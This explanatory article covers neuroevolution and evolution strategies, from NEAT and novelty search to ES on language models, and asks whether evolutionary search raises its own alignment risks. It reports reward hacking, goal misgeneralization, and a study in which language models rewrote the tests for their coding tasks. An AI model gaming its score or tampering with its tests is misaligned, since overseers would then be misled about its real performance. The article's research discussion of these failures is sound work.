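# Neuroevolution and evolution strategies in deep learning, and whether evolutionary search carries alignment risks of its own

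## What evolutionary search is and how it differs from gradient training

Neuroevolution uses evolutionary search to produce artificial neural networks. A program makes many variants of a network, scores each one on a task, discards the poor ones, builds new variants from the rest, and repeats this until one does the task well. The search may change the strengths of a network's connections, their layout, or the rules by which the network learns. Most neural networks in use today are instead produced by gradient training, which calculates how each connection should change to improve the result. Most AI safety research has also concerned gradient training, and it is not obvious how much of that research applies to evolved networks.

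### Networks, losses and rewards

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in data such as pixel values or joint angles, passes them through layers of simple units and produces an output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Training means finding weights that make the network useful.

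To train a network on labelled examples, an engineer chooses a loss, a formula whose value is large when the network's answers are wrong and small when they are right. Backpropagation then works backward through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to compute how fast the loss would change as each weight changes. These rates make up the gradient. The program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new examples.

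Reinforcement learning is for tasks where nobody can supply the right answers in advance. The network, called a policy, chooses actions in an environment, receives rewards, and is trained to earn a high total reward. Most reinforcement learning still uses backpropagation, but with a complication that an example will show.

### One round of each on a simulated walker

Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker* is a standard test environment in which a two-legged robot has to cross slightly uneven ground. At each time step, the network controlling the robot receives 24 numbers, including joint angles, foot contacts and ten range-finder readings, and returns four motor speeds for the hips and knees. The robot earns points for moving forward, which total 300 or more if it reaches the far end. It loses 100 points if it falls, which ends the run, and a small amount for motor effort. Suppose the network has two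 hidden layers of 40 units each. It then has 2,804 adjustable numbers, including the constant that each unit adds to its sum.

In a round of gradient training, the program draws the motor speeds at random from around the four outputs, so the same situation leads to slightly different speeds each time. It runs the walker for several episodes and records every situation, action and reward. It then scores each action by comparing the rewards that followed it with those that usually follow from such a situation. Backpropagation calculates how to change each of the 2,804 numbers to make the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

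In reinforcement learning, however, backpropagation runs only through the network. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* that the learner has no access to the rules for how the environment changes from one state to the next, so it cannot compute a gradient through the environment. Even gradient-based reinforcement learning therefore has to estimate its gradient from random trials.

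*Introduction*, the opening chapter of the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution* by Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen, describes a genetic algorithm that starts with 100 random sets of weights. Each set controls the walker for a complete run, and the total reward from that run is the set's fitness. The program keeps the best 20 sets and replaces the other 80 with offspring. Crossover forms a new set by picking values at random from two or more surviving parents, and mutation changes some of the values at random. The program then tests all 100 sets again. An evolution strategy (ES) instead keeps one central set of weights, makes noisy copies of it and moves it toward the copies that did well.

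Gradient training varies the actions, whereas evolution varies the weights. A post accompanying OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) describes the two methods as "guess and check" on actions and on parameters, respectively. The larger difference is in the feedback each method uses. A walker that earns 120 points for distance and then loses 100 for falling finishes with 20. So does a walker that shuffles forward for 20 points and stands still until time runs out, ignoring the points deducted for using the motors. Gradient training has a step-by-step record showing that the first walker moved well until shortly before it fell, while the genetic algorithm has only the two equal scores.

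Discarding that much information makes training inefficient where a good gradient exists. In preliminary tests on recognizing handwritten digits, OpenAI found ES up to 1,000 times slower than backpropagation. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, the third chapter of the same textbook, reports a single run on that task with a small network. Its accuracy on unseen digits was 98.9% with backpropagation, 98.1% with a sophisticated form of ES, which was the best of the evolutionary methods, and 82.4% with a simple genetic algorithm.

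Control tasks suit evolution better, because the total score doesn't depend on when the reward arrived. On a harder version of the walker, with stumps and pitfalls, the chapter reports an average of over 300 points for an evolved policy and 240 to 250 for PPO, a widely used gradient method. But the evolved policy reached that level only when fitness was the average of 16 runs. With one run per candidate, some weak networks survived because they drew easy terrain. The best result was then 220 to 230, so the choice of score mattered at least as much here as the choice of search method.

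### Two ways for training to go wrong

Evolutionary search and gradient training both optimize a score that people define, so either can lead to reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated measure in a way that defeats its purpose. If the walker's designer wants a brisk gait and awards a point whenever a foot touches the ground, a network that taps one foot on the spot will collect points indefinitely, whichever method produced it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of gradient-based work on large language models, attributes reward hacking to reward functions that are imperfect proxies for the real aim, and adds that each extra term in a reward gives the policy something else to exploit.

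Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the score is exactly right. A system with this problem competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. For example, a warehouse robot might be rewarded for bringing boxes to the loading dock, which is the brightest place on the floor in every training building. In a new building with a dim dock and a large window, the robot might carry its boxes smoothly around shelves and people to the window. If it dropped the boxes or hit the shelves, it would instead be showing a loss of capability. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes losing a capability from keeping it but using it for the wrong goal, and argues that the latter may be more dangerous because a capable agent can reach worse outcomes.

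The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) requires only that the system could achieve the intended goal in the new setting and that its behaviour fits some other goal instead. Such a robot can meet it without "wanting" to reach the window or having any inner representation of a goal. The definition also covers any learning framework, so an evolved network can meet it as readily as a gradient-trained one.

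### From wing design to language models

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, who met as students in Berlin in 1963, developed evolution strategies (ES) over the following decade, and Rechenberg's group applied them to problems such as wing design. Researchers began to evolve neural networks in the late 1980s and turned to control tasks in the 1990s. *Policy Optimization by Genetic Distillation* (2017) lists SANE (1996) and ESP (1999) among the early applications. In 2002, Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced NEAT, a method that evolves a network's layout along with its weights. The field remained small while gradient training became the dominant approach in machine learning. In March 2017, OpenAI reported that ES had trained a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes on 1,440 processor cores. That July, Stanley's *Neuroevolution* (2017) described the field as "making a comeback".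 In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues used ES to adjust every weight in language models of up to eight billion parameters, with only 30 noisy copies per round. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more on networks of a few million parameters at most. By then, other groups had also used language models to propose new variants in evolutionary search.

### Lehman's question

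In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, Joel Lehman (2019), an evolutionary computation researcher then at Uber AI, asked whether evolutionary methods raise different safety concerns from those of mainstream machine learning. Lehman suggested that they might, because they lack "formal gradient-following" and because some of them produce AI through a divergent creative process with no explicit objective to optimize. Lehman left this question open and therefore thought it unclear whether the long-term safety agendas then popular in machine learning would apply to AI produced by the more ambitious kinds of evolution.

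The two suggested reasons are independent of each other, and a further property, searching over systems that go on learning, is independent of both.

Evolutionary search needs only a score for each network, so it can handle networks containing parts with no usable gradient, such as a built-in route planner. It is less clearly separate from gradient training than its name implies. OpenAI describes its evolution strategies (ES) update as equivalent to estimating the gradient of expected reward along random directions, and considers the link with biological evolution very loose. A genetic algorithm that keeps 20 networks and discards 80 doesn't explicitly make such an estimate.

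Evolutionary search is distinct from open-ended search, which has no fixed objective and is meant to keep producing new and varied results. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, define open-ended search independently of the underlying algorithm, which may be evolutionary or gradient-based. Much evolutionary search has a definite target, such as the walker's 300 points. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) observes that much of the neuroevolution literature still tests its agents against relatively explicit objectives.

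*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) argues that open-ended systems could bring catastrophic risks because they are unpredictable, hard to control and prone to cascading misalignment. *Position* (2026) likewise describes a distinct and underexplored class of problems, and calls for safety work before open-ended agents are deployed. If these arguments are sound, they are reasons to worry about open-ended search by any method, but not about an evolution strategy that maximizes a fixed reward.

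A search over learners has a slow outer loop that selects systems and a faster inner loop in which each system learns. Here too, evolutionary and gradient methods can be combined. *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning*, the textbook's twelfth chapter, describes three versions of a technique for finding starting weights from which a network can adapt quickly. MAML, the original, uses gradients in both loops. MAML-Baldwin uses a genetic algorithm in the outer loop and gradient-based reinforcement learning in the inner loop, and ES-MAML uses evolutionary methods in both. In one test, a simulated running robot had to match a target speed that it could discover only through its rewards. A genetic algorithm that evolved fixed weights failed, but MAML-Baldwin evolved starting weights from which the robot reached the target within 30 simulated seconds.

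That arrangement complicates alignment because the outer loop scores the results of learning, while the inner loop produces the weights that finally control the robot. If learning continues after deployment, those weights will keep changing in conditions that the outer loop never scored. This difficulty is not specific to evolution, since MAML also has it and uses gradients in both loops.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

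Salimans and colleagues show mathematically that evolution strategies (ES) resemble measuring a slope by small random steps, and that the resemblance becomes closer as the noise shrinks. Real runs use nonzero noise and a limited number of copies, and a proof about the limit doesn't establish how far they deviate from the ideal case.

Experiments can address that question by using both methods to train the same network on the same task with the same score, so that a difference in behaviour probably comes from the training method. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a language model for brief answers and found that it tended to hack the reward under reinforcement learning unless they added a penalty, whereas its behaviour stayed reasonable under ES. This is direct evidence about the method, but only for one family of tasks and one range of settings. A different noise level or a reward with a different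 loophole might reverse the result.

Inspecting a network can reveal how it works. NEAT produced a controller for balancing two poles on a cart in which, according to *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a single hidden unit computes whether the poles are falling toward or away from each other. Few networks are this easy to interpret, and understanding a network's mechanism doesn't by itself reveal its goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) concluded that nobody could yet show conclusively that a supposed example of goal misgeneralization involved a wrongly learned goal. In realistic settings, it is often hard even to distinguish a wrong goal from a capability failure.

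One well-documented case of an evolved network exploiting its fitness function proves that this can happen, but even many case reports can't establish how often it does. The record is also incomplete because, as Lehman notes, experimenters usually meet such failures while debugging a fitness function, treat them as their own mistakes and leave them out of the published paper. Gradient training produces many cases of reward hacking too, so an evolved case isn't evidence of a problem peculiar to evolution. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied language models that could tamper with the tests for their coding tasks. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, then went back to solving the problems legitimately for a while, and later rewrote the tests successfully.

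Systems in practical use show what happens under real stakes and budgets, which laboratory tasks cannot, but it is hard to isolate causes in them. When an evolutionary program selects among proposals from a language model, gradient training has shaped the proposals and people have written the scoring function, so a bad outcome could come from the model, the scoring function or the selection.

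## NEAT, novelty search and quality diversity

In the walker example, the genetic algorithm searched for good weights in a network whose layout an engineer had fixed. NEAT, short for NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies, searches for the layout as well. It still ranks networks by a fitness function, and some researchers who worked with it came to see that function as an obstacle. They developed novelty search, which ignores the objective, and quality diversity, which looks for many kinds of candidates and the best one of each kind.

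### How NEAT grows a network

Crossover between neural networks can easily destroy abilities that both parents have. Suppose one network has three hidden units that do jobs A, B and C, and another has the same units in the order C, B, A. The order doesn't affect the output, so the networks are equivalent. But a child that takes its first unit from the second network and the rest from the first gets C, B, C, and can't do job A. A layer of n units has n! such orderings. If the parents also differ in layout, they may have no corresponding positions to swap.

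In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002), Stanley and Miikkulainen solved this problem by recording the origin of every connection. A NEAT genome lists a network's units and connections. Each connection gene specifies the two units it joins, a weight, an on/off switch and an innovation number. The initial networks have no hidden units, and every input connects to every output.

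Besides changing weights, mutation can join two unconnected units, or switch off an existing connection and put a new unit in its place. The connection into the new unit gets a weight of 1 and the connection out of it gets the old weight, so at first the network behaves almost as before. Each new connection takes the next innovation number from a global counter. If the same mutation occurs twice in a generation, both copies get the same number. Offspring inherit these numbers unchanged, so two genes with the same number have a common origin, and the program can line them up without analysing what either network does.

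In a small example, a network has inputs X, Y and Z and an output O, and genes 1 to 3 connect the inputs to the output. A mutation then splits the connection from Y by inserting a hidden unit H, which creates genes 4 and 5. One descendant gains a connection from X to H (gene 6), and another gains one from Z to H (gene 7). The table shows one possible child of these two descendants if the second is fitter.

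| Innovation number | Connection | First parent | Second parent (fitter) | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X to O | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | Y to O | −0.4 (off) | −0.4 (off) | −0.4 (off) |
| 3 | Z to O | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Y to H | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | H to O | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 6 | X to H | 0.3 | none | none |
| 7 | Z to H | none | −0.8 | −0.8 |

For each of the five matching genes, the child inherits the version from a randomly chosen parent. Unmatched genes come only from the fitter parent, so the child has gene 7 but not gene 6. If the parents were equally fit, the child would inherit unmatched genes at random too.

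NEAT uses the same numbers to measure how different two networks are:

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W̄

D is the number of disjoint genes, which have no match but fall within the other genome's range of innovation numbers. E is the number of excess genes, which lie beyond that range. W̄ is the average weight difference between matching genes, and N is the number of genes in the larger genome, or 1 if both genomes have fewer than 20. Stanley and Miikkulainen mostly used c₁ = c₂ = 1 and c₃ = 0.4. In the example, gene 6 is disjoint, gene 7 is excess and the matching weights differ by 0.5 on average, so δ = 1 + 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.2.

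NEAT uses this distance to sort the population into species. A network joins the first species whose representative, a random member from the previous generation, is within a threshold distance (usually 3.0). If there is none, it starts a new species. A new unit or connection usually lowers a network's fitness until its weights have had some generations to adjust. To give it that time, NEAT divides each network's fitness by the size of its species and allots offspring to species in proportion to their total adjusted fitness. If one species has 50 networks with a fitness of 100 each and a newer one has five with 60 each, the adjusted totals are 100 and 60, so the newer species gets about 21 of the next 55 places despite its networks' lower fitness.

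### What the experiments showed

Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT mainly on a simulated cart that had to keep two hinged poles of different lengths upright for 100,000 time steps. When the network received the velocities of the cart and poles, NEAT needed an average of 3,600 evaluations to solve the task. ESP, the best earlier neuroevolution method, needed 3,800, which is not a significant difference. But NEAT's networks were smaller, with zero to four hidden units compared with ESP's ten.

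Without the velocities, the network has to infer them from successive positions. On this version, NEAT took 33,184 evaluations, ESP took 169,466, and Cellular Encoding, an older method that also evolved structure, took 840,000. ESP needed more evaluations than NEAT because it got stuck and had to restart about four times per solution, while NEAT never did. Apart from the restarts, the two progressed at similar rates. The three systems' solutions coped about equally well with new starting positions. The comparison included no gradient-based methods.

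The version without velocities also had a loophole, because a network could keep the poles up without estimating the velocities by shaking the cart quickly back and forth. Frédéric Gruau and colleagues, who developed Cellular Encoding, had therefore written a fitness function that penalized oscillation. Stanley and Miikkulainen adopted it, so NEAT's strongest result depended on a fitness function that others had already corrected by hand.

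Stanley and Miikkulainen tested which parts of NEAT mattered by removing them one at a time and repeating the easier task. The averages below exclude runs that found no solution within 1,000 generations.

| Version | Average evaluations | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Random initial layouts | 23,033 | 5% |
| No species, random initial layouts | 25,600 | 25% |
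| No growth, ten hidden units from the start | 30,239 | 80% |

Starting small and growing made the largest difference. The version without growth succeeded in only four of its 20 runs, so its average rests on those four. The test of speciation is harder to interpret, because new structure doesn't survive without species and the experimenters had to supply random layouts at the start. Compared with a version that started from random layouts but kept species, removing species mainly raised the number of failures, from one run in 20 to five. Crossover, the original reason for the innovation numbers, helped least.

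### Why large networks are not grown this way

NEAT gained its efficiency by keeping the number of weights small, whereas modern deep learning uses very large networks. In most of the pole-balancing runs, a new network had a 5% chance of gaining a connection and a 3% chance of gaining a unit, which brings two connection genes with it. At those rates, a line of descent gains about one connection gene every nine generations, so gaining a million would take about nine million generations, with a whole population to test in each. Faster mutation would help, but every addition would still need time to prove useful. Backpropagation computes which way to adjust every weight in a single pass, so engineers can start with a very large network and let training determine what each connection does. The regular layers of such networks also suit graphics processors better than NEAT's irregular networks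 do.

Stanley's later work tried to get around the problem by evolving a compact description of a network instead of listing every connection. A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) is a small network whose units apply functions such as sine waves and bell curves. It takes the coordinates of a point and returns a value, so running it on every pixel position produces an image. Bell curves tend to make the image symmetric, and sine waves tend to make it repeat. HyperNEAT uses a CPPN to set the weights of a larger network. It assigns the larger network's units to positions in space, feeds the coordinates of each pair of units to the CPPN, and uses the output as the weight between them. NEAT evolves only the CPPN, so a few dozen genes can set millions of weights. However, those weights have to follow a pattern simple enough for a small CPPN to produce, whereas gradient training can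 adjust each weight separately.

*Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (2020) argued that a million-fold increase in computing power had put evolutionary computation in a position to "become the next deep learning". The same increase let researchers train much larger networks by gradient descent, and people still choose the broad architecture of most of these networks.

### Searching for novelty

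NEAT's species protect a new structure for a while, but reproduction still depends on the fitness function, which may favour the wrong networks. Evolutionary computation researchers call a problem deceptive when improving the score leads away from the solution. The term does not imply that a network is misleading anyone. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley give the example of a woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the trap, and only pushing them together releases it.

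Their remedy, novelty search, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from those before it. The experimenter describes each behaviour as a list of numbers, such as the coordinates where a robot stops. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours μ₁ to μₖ in this behaviour space:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

If k were 3 and the nearest earlier stopping points were 2, 3 and 7 units away, the novelty would be 4. Lehman and Stanley used k = 15. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of candidates that were highly novel when they appeared, which discourages the search from repeating earlier behaviours. Everything else in NEAT stays the same.

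Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends close to the goal. The robot had six range-finders and four sensors indicating the direction of the goal. Ordinary NEAT scored each robot by how near the goal it stopped, while novelty search scored it by how far its stopping point was from those of other robots. In an easier maze both methods always succeeded, after an average of 56,334 evaluations with ordinary NEAT and 18,274 with novelty search. In a harder maze, which the robot could solve only by first moving well away from the goal, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. Ordinary NEAT succeeded in three, no better than choosing parents at random, which succeeded in four.

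A maze suits novelty search, since a robot that keeps stopping in new places will eventually stop at the goal. Lehman and Stanley therefore also evolved controllers for a two-legged robot, recording its position every second. Across 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, against 2.88 metres for those evolved to walk as far as possible. The single best walker covered 13.7 metres under novelty search and 6.8 metres under selection for distance. More than 40% of the runs that selected for distance settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, probably because lunging forward and falling scores better than an early, clumsy attempt at stepping.

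Novelty search has no objective, but people still write its score. They decide which differences in behaviour count, and they have to check each candidate against the goal to know when to stop. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, robots could score well by wandering to new spots outside without learning to get past obstacles. Novelty search then solved the maze in only five of 100 runs, and fitness-based search in two. Like the walker that taps its foot, these robots scored well without doing what the experimenters had hoped the score would encourage. People who drop the objective therefore still have to choose a measure, and the results may be harder to foresee because a novelty score doesn't specify which behaviour they want.

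### MAP-Elites and goal switching

Novelty search also doesn't reward improving a behaviour once it has been found. Combining novelty and performance in a single contest among all candidates is awkward. In another 2011 paper, Lehman and Stanley compared it to making butterflies and bacteria compete with bears on speed. They proposed the first quality diversity algorithm, in which each candidate competes only with others that behave similarly.

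The most widely used quality diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. Dividing the range of each feature into intervals produces a grid with one cell for each combination of height and weight. The program creates some random robots, measures them and puts each in its cell, keeping only the fastest in any cell. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a mutated copy of the robot in it and measures the copy. If the cell that matches the copy's height and weight is empty or holds a slower robot, the copy goes there and replaces any robot already in it. The result is a map showing the fastest robot found at each height and weight. Researchers have since used such maps to look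 for faults in AI models.

A mutated copy of a tall robot may be short and faster than the best short robot so far. It then takes over that robot's cell, even though its ancestors were not optimized for it. Researchers call this goal switching, and it means that a lineage stuck in one cell can be overtaken by a design that developed in another. Jeff Clune, in *AI-GAs* (2019), compares it to the microwave oven, which uses technology developed for radar.

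Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small networks that had to report whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained a target pattern. The features were a network's connection cost and how far it divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more cells than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and found better networks for them. Its best network overall was also better, even though the ordinary algorithm optimized only for performance. Most of the best networks had parents in nearby cells, but their more distant ancestors were spread across much of the map. Mouret and Clune called these results preliminary and planned to redo every experiment.

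The rate of goal switching varies widely. Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation*, used NEAT to evolve CPPNs combined with signal-processing circuits, and used an existing audio classifier to evaluate the sounds. Each of the classifier's 521 categories, such as banjo or whistling, was a cell. Of the new champions in a category, 63.2% descended directly from the champion of another, compared with 17.9% in an earlier study with images. In *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), nearly all new champions came from other cells when a learning algorithm defined the cells and periodically redrew them, but switching was much rarer when the cells stayed fixed. Because the rate depends so heavily on how the cells are drawn, it can't show how much switching helps.

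Restricting the switching is a better test of whether it helps the search. *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) varied which champions a new candidate could replace, and the results supported the view that switching helps. Mouret and Clune cite a similar finding, that MAP-Elites produced better solutions for each cell than a separate search for that cell.

Jónsson and colleagues found the opposite for ten of their sound categories. Searches devoted to a single category scored higher on average than the search across all 521, although their results varied more and their networks grew much larger. The higher scores may be due to more iterations per category, since each single-category search ran for 50,000 iterations, while the broad search ran for 300,000 across all categories.

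Goal switching also means that the final criterion alone doesn't explain how an evolved network's lineage was selected. A network that produces a banjo sound may have ancestors that survived because their output resembled an echo. These studies don't establish whether the earlier selection still affects a network's behaviour in new conditions.

### How far the case against objectives goes

Lehman and Stanley (2011) claimed from results like these, in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, that in general the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its score becomes as a guide. *AI-GAs* applies this to general intelligence. Selecting bacteria by IQ test scores would achieve nothing, because every bacterium would score zero. Rewarding engineers of an earlier century for heating food ever faster would not have led them to the microwave either. Quanta Magazine's *Computers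 Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* gives a smaller example from Picbreeder, a website for breeding images, where an alien face turned into something like a racecar.

These examples make the claim plausible, but they were chosen in hindsight, so they include indirect routes that succeeded and leave out those that led nowhere. They also don't show that objectives are useless in general. *AI-GAs* itself accepts that aiming at a specific task can work when the learner is already close to solving it.

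The maze experiment is cleaner evidence, but it tests only one objective. Straight-line distance to the goal misled the search, whereas distance along the corridors would not have. But to write that better score, an engineer would already need to know the way through the maze, which is Lehman and Stanley's point. Still, there may be options between a single misleading score and no objective at all. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) argues that a search can solve deceptive problems using objectives, without any explicit mechanism to preserve diversity. By contrast, *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) adds theoretical support to experiments in which quality diversity found better solutions than a search for the single best one. It says this is probably because wider exploration helps the search avoid dead ends.

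The success of novelty search depends on how behaviour is described, but Lehman and Stanley found that a wide range of descriptions worked. The search still solved the hard maze reliably when they recorded 200 of the robot's positions per run instead of one, and when they divided the maze into only 16 squares, though the grid required about three times as many evaluations. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, however, the search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. Robots in quite different parts of the maze can then count as identical, so the search can overlook one that has found the way out of a dead end.

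Mouret and Clune note that novelty search works poorly in very large behaviour spaces. Size alone doesn't seem to be the problem, since using 200 positions, which makes a space of 400 dimensions, did no harm, while removing two walls from the maze did. In the open maze, the search could find endless differences that had nothing to do with the task. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) similarly concludes that the search also needs some pressure toward quality when the space is unbounded or the measure of diversity is unrelated to the desired behaviour.

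MAP-Elites supplies that pressure but requires the user to choose a cell size. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* (2017) found that MAP-Elites explored slowly on a simple test problem. When cells were large, mutations rarely produced a candidate in a new cell, and when cells were small, the algorithm rarely picked a parent at the edge of the explored region.

As late as 2020, according to Colas, Huizinga and colleagues in *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution*, quality diversity also seemed limited to controllers with far fewer parameters than modern deep networks. Random mutation becomes inefficient with so many weights to change, so Colas and colleagues replaced it with evolution strategies.

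## Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms on deep networks

Evolved networks used to be small, typically with tens or hundreds of weights, according to *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017). A network that plays video games from screen images may have millions. In 2017, OpenAI trained networks of this kind with an evolution strategy (ES), and Uber AI Labs trained them with a genetic algorithm. Since 2025, researchers have also used ES on language models with billions of weights.

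### The evolution strategies update

Let θ be the central set of weights in an ES, and θ + σε one of its noisy copies. Here ε is a list of random numbers, one per weight, from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ is the noise scale. If R is the score, the search tries to raise the average score of the copies:

J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)]

To do so, the program needs the slope of J. Moving θ doesn't change the score of any particular set of weights, only how likely the program is to draw that set. The slope can therefore come from the formula for the bell curve, without any derivative of R. For a single weight, the probability density of drawing the value x is proportional to exp(−(x − θ)²/2σ²). Its derivative with respect to θ is the density times (x − θ)/σ², and since x = θ + σε, that factor equals ε/σ. Averaging the score times this factor gives

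∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[R(θ + σε) ε]

The same holds for every weight in a network. In practice, the program tests n copies, averages each copy's score times its noise, divides by σ and moves θ by a small multiple of the result. Because the search tries to maximise the copies' average score, it also favours weights that still work after small random changes.

Suppose there is one weight θ, its current value is 0, the score is R(θ) = −(θ − 3)², and the noise scale is 1. The program draws four noise values.

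| Noise | Noisy weight | Score | Score × noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| −1 | −1 | −16 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −6.25 | −3.125 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −12.25 | 6.125 |

The last column adds up to 15, so the estimated gradient is 15/4 = 3.75. The true gradient is −2(0 − 3) = 6. The estimate has the right sign but is too small because it uses only four samples. The squares of these four noises average 0.625. In a large sample they would average close to 1, and the estimate would be close to 6. Even so, a step of 0.1 times the estimate moves the weight to 0.375 and raises the score from −9 to about −6.9.

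### How OpenAI made it work on deep networks

This formula came from earlier work on natural evolution strategies. Salimans and colleagues made it reliable on deep networks and fast on many processors.

The speed came mainly from shared random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the sequence a random number generator produces, so two computers with the same seed produce the same noise. Every worker has the seeds of all the others. After testing its own noisy copy, each worker sends the others only the copy's score, and every worker then regenerates all the noise and computes the same update. Policy gradient methods spread over many machines have to exchange whole gradients, which contain one number for every weight.

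Mirrored sampling tests each noise sample along with its negative, as in the example. If the program had drawn only 1 and 0.5, the estimate would have been −3.56, which points away from the best weight. This happens because every score in the example is negative, so each copy pushes the weight away from itself unless a copy on the other side cancels the push. Rank shaping replaces the scores with their order from worst to best, so one extreme result can't dominate the update. If the worst copy had scored −1,600 instead of −16, it would still have ranked last of four.

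On some Atari games, the noisy copies tended to choose the same action whatever was on the screen, so their scores did little to guide the search. Salimans and colleagues addressed this with virtual batch normalization, which rescales the activity of a network's units using statistics from a fixed batch of inputs chosen at the start of training. This made the untrained network more sensitive to small changes in the image, so the copies tried a wider range of actions. The researchers found that ES was brittle without changes of this sort to the networks.

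### What it achieved and what it cost

Training the simulated humanoid took about 11 hours on a single 18-core machine and ten minutes on 1,440 cores, so 80 times as many cores made training about 66 times faster. The best gradient methods took about a day. Some of the humanoids trained with ES walked sideways or backwards, which Salimans and colleagues never saw with TRPO, a gradient-based method. They took this as a sign that ES explores differently.

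"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" tested evolution strategies (ES) on 51 Atari games, training each network for a billion frames, which took about an hour per game on 720 processors. It compared the scores with published results for A3C, a gradient-based method, trained for a day. ES scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. It used about three times as many frames as A3C but roughly the same amount of computation, because it doesn't use backpropagation or learn a separate estimate of future rewards.

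ES needed between three and ten times as much data as A3C to match its final scores on most games. On simulated robots, ES needed 7.9 times as many time steps as TRPO on a two-legged walker and 6.9 times as many on a one-legged hopper, but only 0.3 times as many on a swimmer, to reach the level that TRPO reached in five million steps. The extra data matters little in a fast simulator that can run on hundreds of processors, but it would matter a great deal on a physical robot.

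Salimans and colleagues also argued that ES should compare better with policy gradients as episodes get longer. A policy gradient adds up a noisy term for every action, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. ES draws its noise only once per episode. In Pong, they had the network choose an action every frame, or only every second, third or fourth frame. The learning curves looked much the same, and each run converged after around 100 updates.

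### Uber's genetic algorithm and random search

ES estimates a gradient, so its success left open whether a search that doesn't could train a deep network. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested a very simple genetic algorithm on Atari networks with over four million weights. Each generation had about 1,000 networks. The program picked parents at random from the top scorers and added noise to all of a parent's weights, without crossover. It also tested the ten best networks on 30 more episodes each and copied the top scorer unchanged into the next generation. Random seeds determined each network's starting weights and mutations, so a list of seeds, only a few thousand bytes long, was enough to rebuild it.

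They compared the genetic algorithm with ES, A3C and DQN, a gradient method that learns to predict how much reward each action will bring. They also ran random search, which generates networks with random weights and keeps the best. The table shows the game scores; higher is better.

| Game | DQN | A3C | ES | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 978 | 264 | 112 | 143 | 263 |
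| Assault | 4,280 | 5,475 | 1,674 | 649 | 714 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Asteroids | 1,365 | 4,475 | 1,562 | 1,307 | 1,661 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 26,371 | 76,273 |
| Enduro | 729 | −82 | 95 | 36 | 60 |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Gravitar | 473 | 304 | 805 | 431 | 476 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 1,099 | 3,790 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,300 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 |
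| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Zaxxon | 5,363 | 24,622 | 6,380 | 2,538 | 6,180 |

The genetic algorithm, ES and DQN each came first on three games, and A3C on four. The comparison is rough because DQN trained on 200 million frames and the genetic algorithm on a billion, and the A3C scores came from different starting positions. Such and colleagues also chose five of the games because ES did well on them and four because it did badly. When they ran the genetic algorithm for six billion frames, its score rose on every game.

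Random search beat DQN on three games, ES on three and A3C on six. In Frostbite, the player has to jump between moving ice floes to build an igloo and then enter it. One random network did this and scored 3,620. Its median score over 200 new tests was 3,170, so it hadn't just found a lucky sequence of moves.

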